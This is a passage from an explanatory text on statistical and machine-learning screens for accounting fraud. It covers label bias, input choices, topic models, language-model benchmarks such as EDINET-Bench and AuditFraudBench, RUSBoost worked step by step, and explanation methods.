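Undetected frauds distort training, because the model learns from 140 sets of fraudulent accounts as examples of honest ones. They also distort testing, because correct flags on them are counted as errors. Screens C and D both have a measured precision of 7 per cent, but the true figure is 21 per cent for Screen C, which has learned to recognise frauds in general, and 8 per cent for Screen D, which has learned to recognise the kinds that get caught. A regulator with only past labels could not tell which of the two it had.

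Zavitsanos and colleagues measured the effect of delays in discovering misstatements. They trained models on three years of annual reports and tested them on the next year, using restatements as labels because the database gives the date of each one. They then relabelled a training misstatement as clean if the company restated only after the test year, because a regulator at the time would not have known about it. This changed the labels of almost 40 per cent of the misstatements in the training data. For the 2003 test, only about half of the misstatements from 2002 kept their label. The model that read the text of the reports performed significantly worse, though part of its earlier success had come from recognising individual companies. Leaving out the two most recent years made the results worse, perhaps because the older patterns were out of date.

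Hidden fraud does not always spoil a ranking. For any company:

P(label) = P(fraud) × P(caught, if fraud)

If every fraud had the same one-in-three chance of detection, a perfectly trained model would estimate each company's probability of fraud at a third of its true value but would still rank the companies correctly. The ranking becomes wrong when fraud is easier to detect at some kinds of company than at others.

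### Learning the regulator's habits

Suppose that companies of type X have a 4 per cent chance of committing fraud in a given year, and investigators catch a quarter of those frauds. Companies of type Y have a 2 per cent chance, but investigators catch three-quarters of their frauds because they are close to an SEC office. The chance of a fraud label is 1 per cent for X and 1.5 per cent for Y, so the model ranks Y higher, although X is twice as likely to commit fraud. Staff who follow the ranking then read more filings from Y and find more frauds there. Those frauds become labels for the next version of the model, which ranks Y higher still. Testing the model on the SEC's own cases never reveals the error.

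Some evidence suggests that enforcement habits affect the labels. An earlier study concluded that companies audited by the Big Four, the four largest accounting firms, commit less fraud. Yust and his co-authors found that the SEC may instead be less likely to investigate those firms' clients. A screen that used the auditor's name and trained only on SEC cases could reproduce this pattern and direct reviewers away from Big Four clients. The SEC's model for investment advisers, which Bauguess described, carries the same risk because it was trained partly on past examination results. He did not say how the staff guard against it.

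### Partial remedies

The easiest remedy is to combine labels from different sources. Yust and his co-authors recommend using SEC cases that allege fraud together with class actions that judges did not dismiss. Lawyers and the SEC have different reasons for choosing cases, so each list includes some frauds that the other misses. However, somebody still has to read the cases and decide which belong, and that judgement can change the results. Karpoff reports that when researchers swapped one misconduct database for another, only 39 per cent of the findings they checked still held. A combined list also omits frauds that neither the SEC nor any shareholder noticed.

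Another approach is to model detection separately, with one equation for the chance that a company commits fraud and another for the chance that someone catches it. To tell the two apart, the modeller needs something that affects detection but not fraud. The collapse of Andersen did this, but such events are rare. Distance from an SEC office may also affect fraud, because managers who know they are far from one may be more willing to cheat. A related method, positive-unlabelled learning, treats companies without a fraud label as unknown instead of honest. Zavitsanos and colleagues suggest it for future work. It generally needs an estimate of how much fraud is hidden, so if the Andersen figure were used, any error in it would carry over into the screen.

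If the SEC chose companies at random and investigated each one thoroughly, the resulting labels would not depend on whom it already suspected. Such random audits could also supply the first labels for companies with no enforcement history, including AI-run ones. But at the table's rate of 210 frauds in 10,000 firm-years, 500 investigations would find about 10 frauds even if investigators missed nothing, and by chance the number could be 5 or 17. The other 490 or so companies would go through an investigation despite having committed no fraud. The SEC already reviews every company at least once every three years, suspected or not, and the results could serve as a cheaper set of labels. But reviewers work mainly from filings and have no routine access to the underlying contracts and ledgers, so these labels would also often miss carefully constructed frauds.

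## Choosing the inputs: ratios, raw figures and text

Once a modeller has a list of frauds, she has to choose which data about each company to give the model. Accounting researchers began with financial ratios that experts had picked. Some later tried raw figures from the accounts, and others used the text of the filings.

### Ratios and the theory behind them

Each expert ratio is based on a theory of how or why companies cheat. If a company invents sales, nobody pays for them, so unpaid customer bills should grow. If it has many "soft" assets, meaning anything other than cash, plant and equipment, managers have more room to choose flattering values. A company that starts to depreciate its machines more slowly raises its profit without selling more, and one that is about to issue shares has a reason to look healthy. CLS Blue Sky Blog traces some of these ideas to criminology, which explains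 offences by motive, ability and opportunity.

The F-Score grew out of this kind of reasoning. Dechow, Ge and colleagues (2011) compiled a database of misstatements, studied the finances of the companies involved and used the results to build a prediction model. Bao and colleagues took eleven financial ratios from that work and added three more to make a benchmark for their own screen. A short list of inputs gives a reviewer somewhere to start reading. It also suits rare events, because a model with few inputs has fewer ways to fit the quirks of a few hundred frauds.

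Its first weakness is that theories of fraud may be incomplete, since fraudsters try to hide what they do. Bao, Ke and colleagues point out in *Detecting Accounting Frauds in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms* (2015), an early version of the 2020 study, that nobody has a systematic way to check whether experts have thought of every useful ratio.

The second weakness of ratios is that division removes information about a company's size. A company with $30 million of unpaid bills and $200 million of assets has a ratio of 15 per cent, as does one with $3 billion of unpaid bills and $20 billion of assets. If fraud is more common among small companies, a model that receives only the ratio cannot use that fact.

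### Raw figures from the accounts

The data that Bao, Ke and colleagues released with their 2020 article contain 28 raw items for each firm-year.

| Part of the accounts | Items |
|---|---|
| Assets | Cash and short-term investments; short-term investments alone; customer bills; inventories; all current assets; property, plant and equipment; other investments; total assets |
| Debts and owners' capital | Bills owed to suppliers; debt due within a year; all current liabilities; long-term debt; taxes payable; total liabilities; common equity; preferred stock; retained earnings |
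| Profit and loss | Sales; cost of goods sold; depreciation; interest; income taxes; income before extraordinary items; net income |
| Money raised in the year | New long-term debt; sales of shares |
| Stock market | Share price at year end; number of shares |

Experts still influenced this list. Most of it comes from Mark Cecchini and colleagues, who in 2010 collected 40 items that earlier fraud researchers had used to calculate their variables, then dropped any that were missing too often. Bao and colleagues kept the items that made up the experts' ratios and used the training procedure to determine how to combine them.

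Decision trees can approximate a ratio without dividing one number by another. A tree sorts companies by a series of yes-or-no tests, each on a single item. Suppose fraud is more common among companies whose customers owe them more than a quarter of a year's sales. No single test captures this, because $15 million of unpaid bills is a lot for a company with sales of $40 million and little for one with sales of $400 million. But a tree can first separate the companies with sales below $40 million, then pick out those owed more than $10 million. Every company that passes both tests is owed more than a quarter of its sales. For companies with sales between $40 million and $80 million, a cut-off of $20 million does the same.

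The result is a staircase that approximates a straight line, and it misses some companies near the edge of each step. For example, a company owed $15 million on sales of $44 million, or 34 per cent, falls short of the $20 million cut-off. More splits make the steps smaller, and an ensemble averages many trees with different steps. But each split divides the known frauds into smaller groups, so a single tree soon runs out of them. More splits also can't supply the previous year's figures. The 28 items cover one year, while more than half of the expert ratios measure a change from the year before.

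Cecchini's team instead generated ratios mechanically. For every pair of items, A and B, their program calculated A/B and B/A in each of two years, then the change in each ratio between the years. With six numbers for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 items, this produced 1,656 ratios. They then used a support vector machine, a method that looks for the boundary leaving the widest gap between two groups, to separate frauds from other companies.

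In their 2015 paper, Bao and colleagues found that a simple model using raw items did about as well as a complicated one using ratios, and better than a simple model using ratios chosen by experts. They trained on data from 1991 onwards and tested on 17,716 firm-years from 2003 to 2005, which included 118 frauds. A logistic regression on 24 raw items had an AUC of 0.747, compared with 0.638 on eleven expert ratios and 0.654 on fourteen. Cecchini's model, which used 1,656 mechanical ratios, had an AUC of 0.740.

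The advantage over the experts is uncertain. The p-values were 0.057 and 0.074, so chance could produce gaps that large more than 5 per cent of the time, the usual limit. The gain also disappeared among the 1 per cent of firm-years with the highest scores, the ones a regulator would read. In that group, 1.69 per cent were frauds with the raw items and 1.68 per cent with the eleven ratios. Either way, staff would find about three frauds in 177 files, compared with about one if they picked files at random.

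The inputs to the regression were not entirely raw either, because the researchers divided each of a company's figures by the length of its whole list of figures, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the list held only unpaid bills of 30 and sales of 40, its length would be 50 and the inputs would be 0.6 and 0.8. A company with both figures ten times larger would have the same inputs. Each input was in effect a ratio of one item to the company's overall size, so the test compared ratios designed by experts with ratios that anyone could calculate without a theory.

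The methods also ranked differently in another test. For 2003 to 2008, CLS Blue Sky Blog reports an AUC of 0.672 for the expert ratios and 0.626 for Cecchini's method. Those figures predate the correction to the 2020 study, but they are a reason not to treat the early ranking as settled.

RUSBoost, the ensemble that Bao and colleagues preferred, also used raw items. In the 2015 version, cash, total assets, the number of shares and the share price contributed most to its predictions. Sales came seventeenth, although revenue was the account that the AAERs most often found misstated. Bao and colleagues suggest that the number of shares matters because companies often issue stock while they are misstating their accounts. That may be right, but a reviewer who learns that a company scored high because of its total assets still doesn't know which part of the filing to check.

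### Counting words

Managers who falsify figures often adjust them to resemble competitors' figures or their own past results, so a screen that uses only numbers can miss a fraud for years. In *What Are You Saying?*, Brown, Crowley and Elliott (2020) give this as a reason to analyze the text as well. Most of the useful text is in Management's Discussion and Analysis (MD&A), the part of the 10-K where managers explain the year's results in their own words.

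The SEC's first experiments with text counted words. After the 2008 financial crisis, its staff asked whether they could have used company filings to detect the danger from credit default swaps, contracts that compensate one party if a borrower fails to repay. Heavy exposure to these contracts had helped to spread the crisis. Bauguess reports that three banks were the first to mention them in a 10-K, in 1998, and that more than 100 companies had done so by 2004. Mentions rose sharply only in 2009, when the crisis was already under way. Newspaper coverage grew only slightly earlier, with a tenfold rise in articles in 2008.

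The test failed as an early warning partly because companies wrote about the danger only after everyone knew of it. Bauguess also pointed out that an earlier rise in mentions would have helped only someone who already knew which phrase to count. This problem led the SEC's staff to methods that find themes without search terms chosen in advance.

### Topic modelling

The best-known of these methods is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003. It treats a topic as a list of words with a probability for each, and a document as a mixture of topics. It then imagines that a writer produces each word by picking a topic at random from the document's mixture and picking a word at random from that topic. The probability of any word in a document is therefore:

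P(word in document) = sum over topics of P(topic in document) × P(word in topic)

Suppose there are two topics, growth and cash needs. The word "liquidity" has a probability of 0.01 in the growth topic and 0.08 in the cash topic. In a filing that is 75 per cent growth and 25 per cent cash needs, the chance that any given word is "liquidity" is 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.0275. The cash topic accounts for 0.02 of that, so if the word appears, there is a 73 per cent chance it came from the cash topic.

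In practice nobody knows the mixtures or the probabilities in advance, which is why the method's name includes "latent". The computer has to work backwards from the words. One common procedure is:

1. The researcher chooses the number of topics, and the program assigns every word in every filing to one of them at random.
2. The program takes one word and calculates two things for each topic: how common the topic is in the rest of that filing, and how common the word is in that topic across all filings.
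3. It multiplies the two and reassigns the word at random, with odds in proportion to the products. In the example, "liquidity" would go to the cash topic 73 times in 100.
4. It does the same for every other word and repeats the whole pass many times, until the topics stop changing much.
5. Someone reads the most probable words in each topic and gives it a name.

The "Dirichlet" in the name is the probability distribution that supplies the starting assumptions about the mixtures. Modellers usually set it so that each filing concentrates on a few topics.

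The share of each topic in a filing can then go into a fraud model like any other number. LDA uses no fraud labels. It also ignores word order, so "profit rose while costs fell" and "costs rose while profit fell" are identical inputs. It can therefore measure how much a company writes about its costs, but not whether those statements are true.

### How charged companies write

Craig Lewis, who had presented the AQM, applied the method to fraud with Gerard Hoberg. In *Do fraudulent firms produce abnormal disclosure?* (2017), they found that companies committing fraud gave fewer details about the sources of their performance and wrote more about its positive aspects.

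In a working paper, Hoberg and Lewis (2015) studied 49,039 firm-years from 1997 to 2008, using AAERs as fraud labels. They compared each company's MD&A with those of industry peers of similar size and age, and with its own MD&As from before the fraud and after the SEC's release. The unusual text appeared only in the fraud years, so it is unlikely to reflect just the companies' house style.

The differences depended on the type of fraud. Companies that inflated revenue wrote more about revenue growth. Those that understated expenses wrote more about their spending on research and development, which investors tend to like. In general, companies committing fraud wrote more about acquisitions and less about possible cash shortages. They also wrote less about their management team, perhaps because managers wanted some distance from the document.

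Hoberg and Lewis also tested whether pressure to raise money led companies to write this way. When investors pull out of a mutual fund, the fund may have to sell shares, which makes it harder for the companies it holds to raise capital. After such forced sales, the companies' text moved closer to that of known frauds, and more of the companies later appeared in AAERs. This is better evidence of a motive than a simple correlation, because the companies did not cause the selling. But all the fraud labels came from the SEC, so the pattern may partly reflect how companies write when they commit the kinds of fraud that get caught.

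Brown and colleagues tested how much topics add to a screen. They ran LDA on 131,528 annual reports filed between 1994 and 2012, in rolling five-year windows, and used the topics from each window to score the following year's reports. Adding topics to a model that already had financial variables and measures of writing style improved the detection of high-risk cases by up to 59 per cent with AAER labels and up to 50 per cent with restatement labels, but by only 6 per cent with labels from amended annual reports. These gains are relative to models that found few frauds without topics. For the AAER and restatement labels, topics combined with financial variables worked best, which suggests that text is more useful alongside the numbers than in place of them.

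The team's favourite example is the jewellery chain Zales, which improperly recorded television advertising costs as an asset from 2004 to 2009, delaying the expense and raising its profit. According to Lee, writing for Singapore Management University, the topic model gave Zales a higher score than 97 per cent of American public companies in every year from 2005 to 2009. That would have been a useful hint, but in a market of 7,400 companies the top 3 per cent would include about 220 others each year.

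### Language models as readers

A large language model can take in a whole filing, including the order of its words, and assess it for fraud without any training on fraud cases. Sugiura, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *EDINET-Bench*, tested this on Japanese annual reports. They collected 6,712 amended reports from the past ten years and used a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to read the stated reason for each amendment. It classed 668 reports as related to fraud, and when the researchers read the reasons for these themselves, fewer than 5 per cent looked like mistakes. For comparison, they randomly drew one report from each of 700 other companies. The final test set had 122 fraudulent reports and 102 others, and the models had to estimate the probability of fraud for each.

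| Model | Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (trained) | Tables only | 0.75 |
| Random forest (trained) | Tables and text | 0.73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Tables only | 0.63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Tables and text | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | Tables only | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | Tables and text | 0.67 |

The random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, was trained on 865 labelled reports, while the language models were given none. The gap of 0.02 between the best random forest and the best language model means little on only 224 reports. The text clearly helped the language models but made the random forest slightly worse.

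The instructions may have limited the language models' performance when they were given only tables, because they stated that an accountant had verified the report and that the figures were consistent, and directed the models to focus on non-numerical warning signs. Some models also counted a well-known audit firm in a company's favour, and a screen trained on SEC cases could learn to do the same from enforcement patterns. Cost is not an obstacle, since one pass through 7,400 companies would cost about $740, at about 10 cents a report.

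*AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test for newer models, built from 84 SEC enforcement cases and divided into three tasks. In the first, the model receives a company's original figures, its corrected figures and the managers' explanation of the results, and judges whether the explanation was misleading. In the second, it receives only a passage from the filing and judges whether that passage is misleading. In the third, it reads a description of the misconduct and classifies it as one of five types, such as booking revenue too early or delaying expenses.

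Most models scored 100 per cent on the first task. On the second, the best model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, scored 24.5 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 4.1 per cent. GPT-5.5 did best on the third, with 52.2 per cent.

Every item in the first two tasks is misleading, so a program that always answered "misleading" would score 100 per cent on both, but it would also flag every honest company. The first task is also easier than real screening, since the corrected figures do not exist until someone has found the problem. In the second task, GPT-5.5 objected to only about 12 of 294 misleading passages, but a sentence that credits growth to strong demand may look normal to anyone who doesn't have the accounts. On the third task, always choosing the most common type would score 37 per cent, so 52.2 per cent is a modest improvement.

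### Does the model already know the answer?

Researchers can withhold later data from a screen they train themselves, but not from a commercial language model, which may have been trained on news stories about the fraud it is supposed to detect. Zavitsanos and colleagues had earlier found a milder form of this problem in their own text-based model, which partly recognised individual companies.

Sugiura and colleagues checked in two ways whether the models were relying on memory. They gave seven models the tables from the test reports and asked them to name the company, and none was right more than 5 per cent of the time. They also compared scores by year, reasoning that a model that relied on memory should do worse on recent reports, and saw no such decline.

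The name check doesn't cover the setting in which the language models did best, where they had text as well as tables. The tables contain no company names, but the text can identify a company through its history, products or place of business. The authors accept that they can't rule out contamination, and say that a clean test would need reports published after a model's training data ends. This would be slow for American frauds, because if a fraud takes about five years to reach an AAER, the model under test will be obsolete by the time the labels exist.

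Models may also have seen the AuditFraudBench cases in training, because the SEC's releases are public. The poor scores on misleading passages suggest that memory did not help much there, but a high score from a future model would be hard to interpret.

### Missing evidence and faulty tags

All of these inputs come from what the company reports about itself. If a manager records the revenue, the customer's debt and the cost of the goods for a fictitious sale, the accounts balance and the ratios can look ordinary for some time. The evidence of the fraud is in the shipping records or in an email to the customer. Liu and colleagues give the example of a company that credits its growth to customer demand and leaves out the unusually long payment terms behind it. Sugiura and colleagues suggest that future tests should let models consult receipts, meeting minutes and news, as professionals do.

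Errors in the data are a separate problem. Suppose a company gets the scale wrong and tags sales of $40 million as $40 billion. An expert ratio of unpaid bills to sales drops from 75 per cent to 0.075 per cent, but ratios that don't use sales are unaffected. With the scaling that Bao and colleagues applied to their regression, the same error shrinks all the other inputs. In the two-item example, the length of the list rises from 50 to about 40,000, and the input for unpaid bills falls from 0.6 to 0.00075. Simple checks, such as whether assets equal liabilities plus owners' capital, catch some mistakes, but that one would miss a wrong sales figure.

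Missing data can also distort a screen. Tagging began only in 2009, so Liu and colleagues had no tagged figures for older cases. Most of the AAER labels that researchers use come from before then, and Bao and colleagues took their figures from Compustat, a commercial database. A regulator that trained a screen on Compustat and ran it on XBRL would have to make sure that both defined each item the same way. Text can be missing too. EDINET-Bench lost about a fifth of its reports because of problems reading the documents, and Hoberg and Lewis could extract the MD&A from just over 90 per cent of 10-Ks. One common reason for the failures was that a company had put its discussion in a separate annual report and merely referred to it. Bauguess said that "good data is better than more data", and that no algorithm makes up for collecting information badly.

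If the SEC adopts its proposal for half-yearly reporting, screens that use only annual reports, including those of Bao, Brown and Hoberg and their colleagues, will lose no data. But quarterly reports matter in enforcement, since 136 of the 295 filings in AuditFraudBench are 10-Qs. If a company sells $50 million a quarter and books $10 million of July's sales in June, its second-quarter revenue is 20 per cent too high, but its half-year revenue is only 10 per cent too high. The resulting shortfall would normally appear in the third-quarter report in the autumn. Under half-yearly reporting, it would not appear until the annual report early the next year, and by then the company could have pulled forward enough new sales to cover it.

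## Training an ensemble on rare frauds

A modeller has few frauds to train on, whichever inputs she chooses. *Prediction*, a textbook chapter on statistical learning in accounting research, shows how badly an ordinary classifier performs with so few. Its example uses the 28 raw items from Bao and colleagues and an imagined analyst working in September 2002. She has 67,174 firm-years, of which 209 (0.31 per cent) are labelled as frauds based on the AAERs that the SEC had released by then. The share is so low partly because labels arrive late. At that point, 90 per cent of the firm-years in 2000 that eventually led to an AAER had no label.

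The chapter fits a logistic regression to these data and classifies a firm-year as a fraud if its estimated probability of fraud is above one half. The regression found one of the 209 frauds. In a stricter test, which set aside a fifth of the companies at a time and fitted the model to the rest, it found none and wrongly flagged 17 firm-years. It classified 99.66 per cent of firm-years correctly, slightly less than the 99.69 per cent it would have scored by classifying none as frauds.

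Fitting favours models that classify the most cases correctly, and almost all cases are honest. Suppose a decision tree isolates a group of companies of which 30 per cent committed fraud, about a hundred times the usual rate. A regulator would want to read every filing from that group, but the tree labels the whole group honest because most of the companies in it are.

A lower cut-off would catch more frauds, and a screen that only ranks companies doesn't need a cut-off. But the ranking was also poor. A version of the regression that penalises large weights had an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.57 on companies outside its training data.

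### RUSBoost step by step

RUSBoost, which Seiffert and colleagues published in 2008, is a variant of an older method called AdaBoost. AdaBoost builds an ensemble one small tree at a time and makes each new tree concentrate on the cases that earlier trees got wrong. RUSBoost adds random undersampling, the "RUS" in its name, which discards most of the honest cases before fitting each tree. With N firm-years and M trees, the procedure is:

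1. Give every firm-year the same weight, w = 1/N.
2. Keep the frauds, and discard non-frauds at random until the two groups are equal in number (or in some other chosen ratio).
3. Fit a small tree to this reduced sample, counting each firm-year according to its weight.
4. Apply the tree to all N firm-years, including the discarded ones. Its error, err, is the total weight of the firm-years it got wrong divided by the total weight of all of them.
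5. Give the tree a vote, α = L × ln((1 − err)/err), where L is a setting called the learning rate. With L = 1, an error of 0.5 earns a vote of zero and an error of 0.1 earns 2.2.
6. Multiply the weight of every firm-year that the tree got wrong by e^α.
7. Return to step 2 with a fresh random draw, and stop after M trees.
8. Score each firm-year by adding up the votes, with a plus sign for each tree that classed it as a fraud and a minus sign for each that did not.

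Programs differ in how they treat the frauds in step 2. In the 2015 version of their study, Bao and colleagues used every fraud in every round. The program in *Prediction* draws frauds at random with replacement, so a round can include one fraud twice and leave out another.

### Two rounds on ten firm-years

The companies in this example are invented and similar in size. Three of the ten firm-years are frauds, a far higher share than in real data. Each tree makes a single yes-or-no test, and the learning rate is 1.

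| Firm-year | Label | Unpaid customer bills ($m) | Raised by selling shares ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fraud | 30 | 0 |
| B | Fraud | 24 | 10 |
| C | Fraud | 9 | 15 |
| D | Honest | 6 | 1 |
| E | Honest | 12 | 12 |
| F | Honest | 16 | 18 |
| G | Honest | 27 | 2 |
| H | Honest | 8 | 3 |
| I | Honest | 14 | 4 |
| J | Honest | 11 | 5 |

In round 1, every firm-year starts with a weight of 0.1. The program keeps A, B and C and happens to draw D, E and F from the seven honest firm-years. The best single test on these six is whether unpaid bills exceed $20 million, which misclassifies only C. Applied to all ten, the test also wrongly flags G, which was not among the six. The error is therefore (0.1 + 0.1)/1.0 = 0.2, and the vote is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 = 1.39. The program multiplies the weights of C and G by 4, to 0.4 each, which raises the total weight to 1.6.

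In round 2, the program draws G, H and I alongside the three frauds. C and G now count four times as much as the others, so misclassifying either one adds four times as much to the error. A test based on unpaid bills can't get both right, because G has three times as many as C. The best test is whether the company raised more than $7 million by selling shares, which misses only A in this sample. On all ten firm-years it also wrongly flags E and F. The error is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/1.6 = 0.1875, and the vote is ln(0.8125/0.1875) = 1.47. The program then multiplies the weights of A, E and F by 4.33.

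| Firm-year | Label | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Weight after round 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Fraud | Fraud | Fraud | 0.10 | 2.85 |
| C | Fraud | Honest | Fraud | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| E | Honest | Honest | Fraud | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| F | Honest | Honest | Fraud | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| A | Fraud | Fraud | Honest | 0.43 | −0.08 |
| G | Honest | Fraud | Honest | 0.40 | −0.08 |
| D, H, I, J | Honest | Honest | Honest | 0.10 each | −2.85 |

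If a tie counts as half, the AUC is 0.76 for the first tree alone, 0.69 for the second and 0.83 for the two together. These figures are inflated because they come from the training data. The table also shows that a third tree would need another input to separate C from E and F, and A from G. Those five firm-years now have most of the weight.

The proportions are very different in real data, which changes the effect of the weights. If the first tree wrongly flags 30 per cent of the honest firm-years among the analyst's 67,174 and misses half of the frauds, its error is about 0.30, of which the missed frauds contribute less than 0.002. The tree's vote therefore depends almost entirely on false alarms, and most of the extra weight goes to honest companies that resemble frauds. A tree that labelled every firm-year honest would have an error of only 0.003 and receive a very large vote. The random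 undersampling in step 2 prevents this, because labelling everything honest is no better than chance when the tree is fitted to equal numbers of frauds and non-frauds.

### Choosing the settings

The formulas above leave several numbers for the modeller to choose before training starts.

The number of trees determines how much of the honest data the ensemble uses. With 209 frauds and equal sampling, each tree uses 209 of the 66,965 honest firm-years. An ensemble of 300 trees would leave about 39 per cent of the honest firm-years unused, while one of 3,000 trees would use almost all of them. More trees take longer to compute and can fit the quirks of the training data too closely.

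**Leaf size** is the smallest number of firm-years that a tree may put in one of its final groups. A tree with a leaf size of one can memorise a single company, but if the leaf size is very large, the tree can't separate out a small, suspicious group. Some modellers instead limit the tree's depth, which is the number of tests in a row.

The **learning rate** shrinks every tree's vote. At a rate of 0.1, the first tree in the example would have had a vote of 0.14 instead of 1.39, and the weights of C and G would have risen only to 0.115. Each tree then makes a smaller correction to the earlier ones, so the ensemble usually needs more trees.

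The **sampling ratio** is the number of non-frauds kept for each fraud. Bao and colleagues used a ratio of one to one. With a ratio of two to one, each tree trains on more kinds of honest companies but is less likely to flag any company.

A modeller needs a third set of data, the validation data, to make these choices. Results on the training data favour whichever model memorises most. If she tries 160 combinations on the test years and reports the best one, she has picked it partly for luck, and her figure will overstate how well the screen works on new companies. She therefore looks at the test data only once, after fixing every setting.

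Bao, Ke and colleagues tried fourteen values between 100 and 3,000 for the number of trees. They trained each version on data from 1991 to 1999 and chose the one with the highest AUC in 2001. *Prediction* objects that settings chosen on one year may suit only that year. It uses five-fold cross-validation instead, which divides the companies into five groups and validates on each in turn after training on the other four.

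Bao and colleagues rejected this method because it can train on later years and predict earlier ones, which a regulator could never do. According to the chapter, they confused validation with testing. A fraud from 1999 can help show whether deep or shallow trees work better on a company from 1993, provided the final test uses only years after the training data. That seems right, but it assumes that the best settings stay much the same from one period to another.

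All of a company's years must stay in the same group when the data are split into training and validation sets. The chapter gives the example of an input that records whether the finance chief's initials are "AF", as Andrew Fastow's were at Enron. If Enron's accounts for 1998 and 1999 are in the training data and those for 2000 are in the validation data, this useless input will look valuable because it identifies Enron. Keeping all of Enron's years in one group prevents this.

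With the companies grouped this way, the chapter compared 160 combinations of settings for RUSBoost. The best, with an AUC of 0.697, used 300 trees up to 15 tests deep, a learning rate of 0.01 and two non-frauds for each fraud. The exact choice mattered little, since the sixth-best combination reached 0.688 with 200 shallower trees. AdaBoost without undersampling reached at most 0.650. In the test years 2003 to 2008, RUSBoost's AUC averaged 0.705 and AdaBoost's averaged 0.666. AdaBoost was slightly ahead in 2006, and the chapter did not check whether chance could explain the average gap.

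### Support vector machines

A different remedy keeps all the data and penalizes some mistakes more than others. One method that allows this is the support vector machine, the boundary-finding method that Cecchini's team used. Because no boundary separates frauds perfectly from other companies, it allows errors but penalizes them, and the modeller can set a larger penalty for a missed fraud than for a false alarm. Four members of Bao's team tried this in a 2016 conference paper, alongside ensembles, without resampling the data. They judged the results by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of frauds and the share of honest firm-years that a model classes correctly. A model that classes every firm-year as honest scores only 50 per cent.

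Cecchini's team added a kernel, a formula that measures how alike two companies are. Their "financial" kernel gives the similarity that two companies' lists of ratios would have, without writing out the lists. Suppose one company has unpaid bills of 30 and sales of 40, and another has 20 and 40. The ratios of bills to sales and sales to bills are 0.75 and 1.33 for the first, and 0.5 and 2 for the second. Multiplying matching ratios and adding gives 0.75 × 0.5 + 1.33 × 2 = 3.04. The kernel gets the same answer directly from the raw figures:

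(30 × 20)/(40 × 40) + (40 × 40)/(30 × 20) = 0.375 + 2.667 = 3.04

The same shortcut works for all 1,656 of the team's ratios. A new company's score is then a weighted sum of its similarities to certain companies in the training data, with positive weights for frauds and negative weights for the others.

Cecchini's team trained a model on AAER labels. Bao and colleagues report that it outperformed traditional models, including the ratio-based regression of Dechow and colleagues. Its lead over expert ratios disappeared when Bao and colleagues extended the test years to 2008. They reported that RUSBoost outperformed both methods, a result Walker disputed after re-running their code.

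### Gradient boosting and other samples

Gradient boosting also adds trees one at a time, but it fits each new tree to the current ensemble's errors instead of raising weights. The error for each firm-year is its label (1 or 0) minus the estimated probability of fraud. If the model starts by giving every firm-year the average probability of 0.0031, each fraud has an error of +0.9969 and each honest firm-year an error of −0.0031. The analyst's 209 frauds then have about as much total error, ignoring sign, as her 66,965 honest firm-years, so the first tree can reduce the error by separating the frauds from the rest.

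In *Using machine learning to detect misstatements*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues (2020) applied the method to data on companies' accounts, share prices, governance and auditors. Their labels were material misstatements, a broader group than the frauds in AAERs. They narrowed the list of restatements used in an earlier version of the paper, because many of those that companies had not announced in a current report were minor. Accounting variables detected misstatements poorly on their own but became important in combination with audit and market variables. For example, a high level of unpaid bills might matter only at a company whose auditor has just left. Trees can pick up such combinations without anyone specifying them.

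The machine-learning methods beat logistic regression, and most of the gaps between models were larger than chance would explain. But the method was very poor at predicting the first year of a misstatement. When the researchers dropped companies that already had a restatement in the training data, the methods kept their lead over the regression but caught fewer cases. Much of the success seems to come from misstatements already under way and from companies that had restated before. The researchers also report that the screen caught 29 misstatements linked to 20 AAERs, all at least a year before the SEC's notice. AAERs usually appear years after the accounts they concern, so this lead is less impressive than it sounds.

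The same team tested another way of discarding honest cases, which Perols, Bowen and colleagues had proposed in *Finding needles in a haystack* and Bertomeu and colleagues call non-random undersampling. On the misstatement data, it had an AUC of 0.694 and caught 60.0 per cent of restatements and 81.1 per cent of AAERs. That was better than logistic regression but slightly worse than gradient boosting or RUSBoost. The researchers note that misstatements are more common than AAERs, so the sampling method had less imbalance to correct. It could still do better on AAER labels.

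Evidence from China favours undersampling. In *Predicting accounting fraud using imbalanced ensemble learning classifiers*, Rahman and Zhu (2023) compared logistic regression with four ensembles on 33,544 firm-years of Chinese listed companies from 1998 to 2017, using 12 ratios and 28 raw items as predictors. They measured performance by AUC and by the area under the precision-recall curve, which falls more when false alarms rank near the top of the list. All four ensembles beat logistic regression. The two that undersample are RUSBoost and CUSBoost, which groups the honest companies into clusters and samples from each. They did better on average than AdaBoost and XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting. A combination of all four had the highest average scores.

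Bertomeu's team found that gradient boosting performed at least as well as the alternatives, while Rahman and Zhu found that XGBoost performed worse than RUSBoost. The studies used different countries, labels and inputs, so neither result proves that one algorithm is better at detecting fraud in general. A regulator would have to compare the algorithms on its own data.

### Explaining a score

A reviewer who opens a flagged filing wants to know where to look. With a logistic regression, she can multiply each input by its weight and see which products are largest. She can't do this with an ensemble of 300 trees, each up to 15 tests deep. Even a single tree can be hard to interpret. In the single tree that *Prediction* fits, the first test is on the year-end share price, which has no obvious connection with false accounts.

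Variable importance, a common summary, adds up how much each input improved the trees' splits across the ensemble. It describes the model as a whole rather than any particular company. Bertomeu and colleagues also used a program called inTrees, which extracts short if-then rules from the trees. A rule can describe a group at greater risk, and a reviewer can check whether a company belongs to it.

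Modellers often use Shapley values, an idea from game theory, to explain one company's score. The method starts from the average score and measures how much the score changes when the model is given each input. Because the change can depend on the order of the inputs, the method averages over every possible order. In the worked example, each tree uses one input, so the order doesn't matter. The average score of the ten firm-years is −0.85. B's unpaid bills add 1.94 and its share sales add 1.76, for a score of 2.85. C's unpaid bills subtract 0.83 and its share sales add 1.76, for a score of 0.08.

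E and F, which are honest, get exactly the same explanation as C. The method correctly describes why the ensemble gave them that score, but the explanation contains no evidence about whether anyone falsified the accounts. Selling shares may give managers a motive to cheat, or the company may simply be raising money to build a factory.

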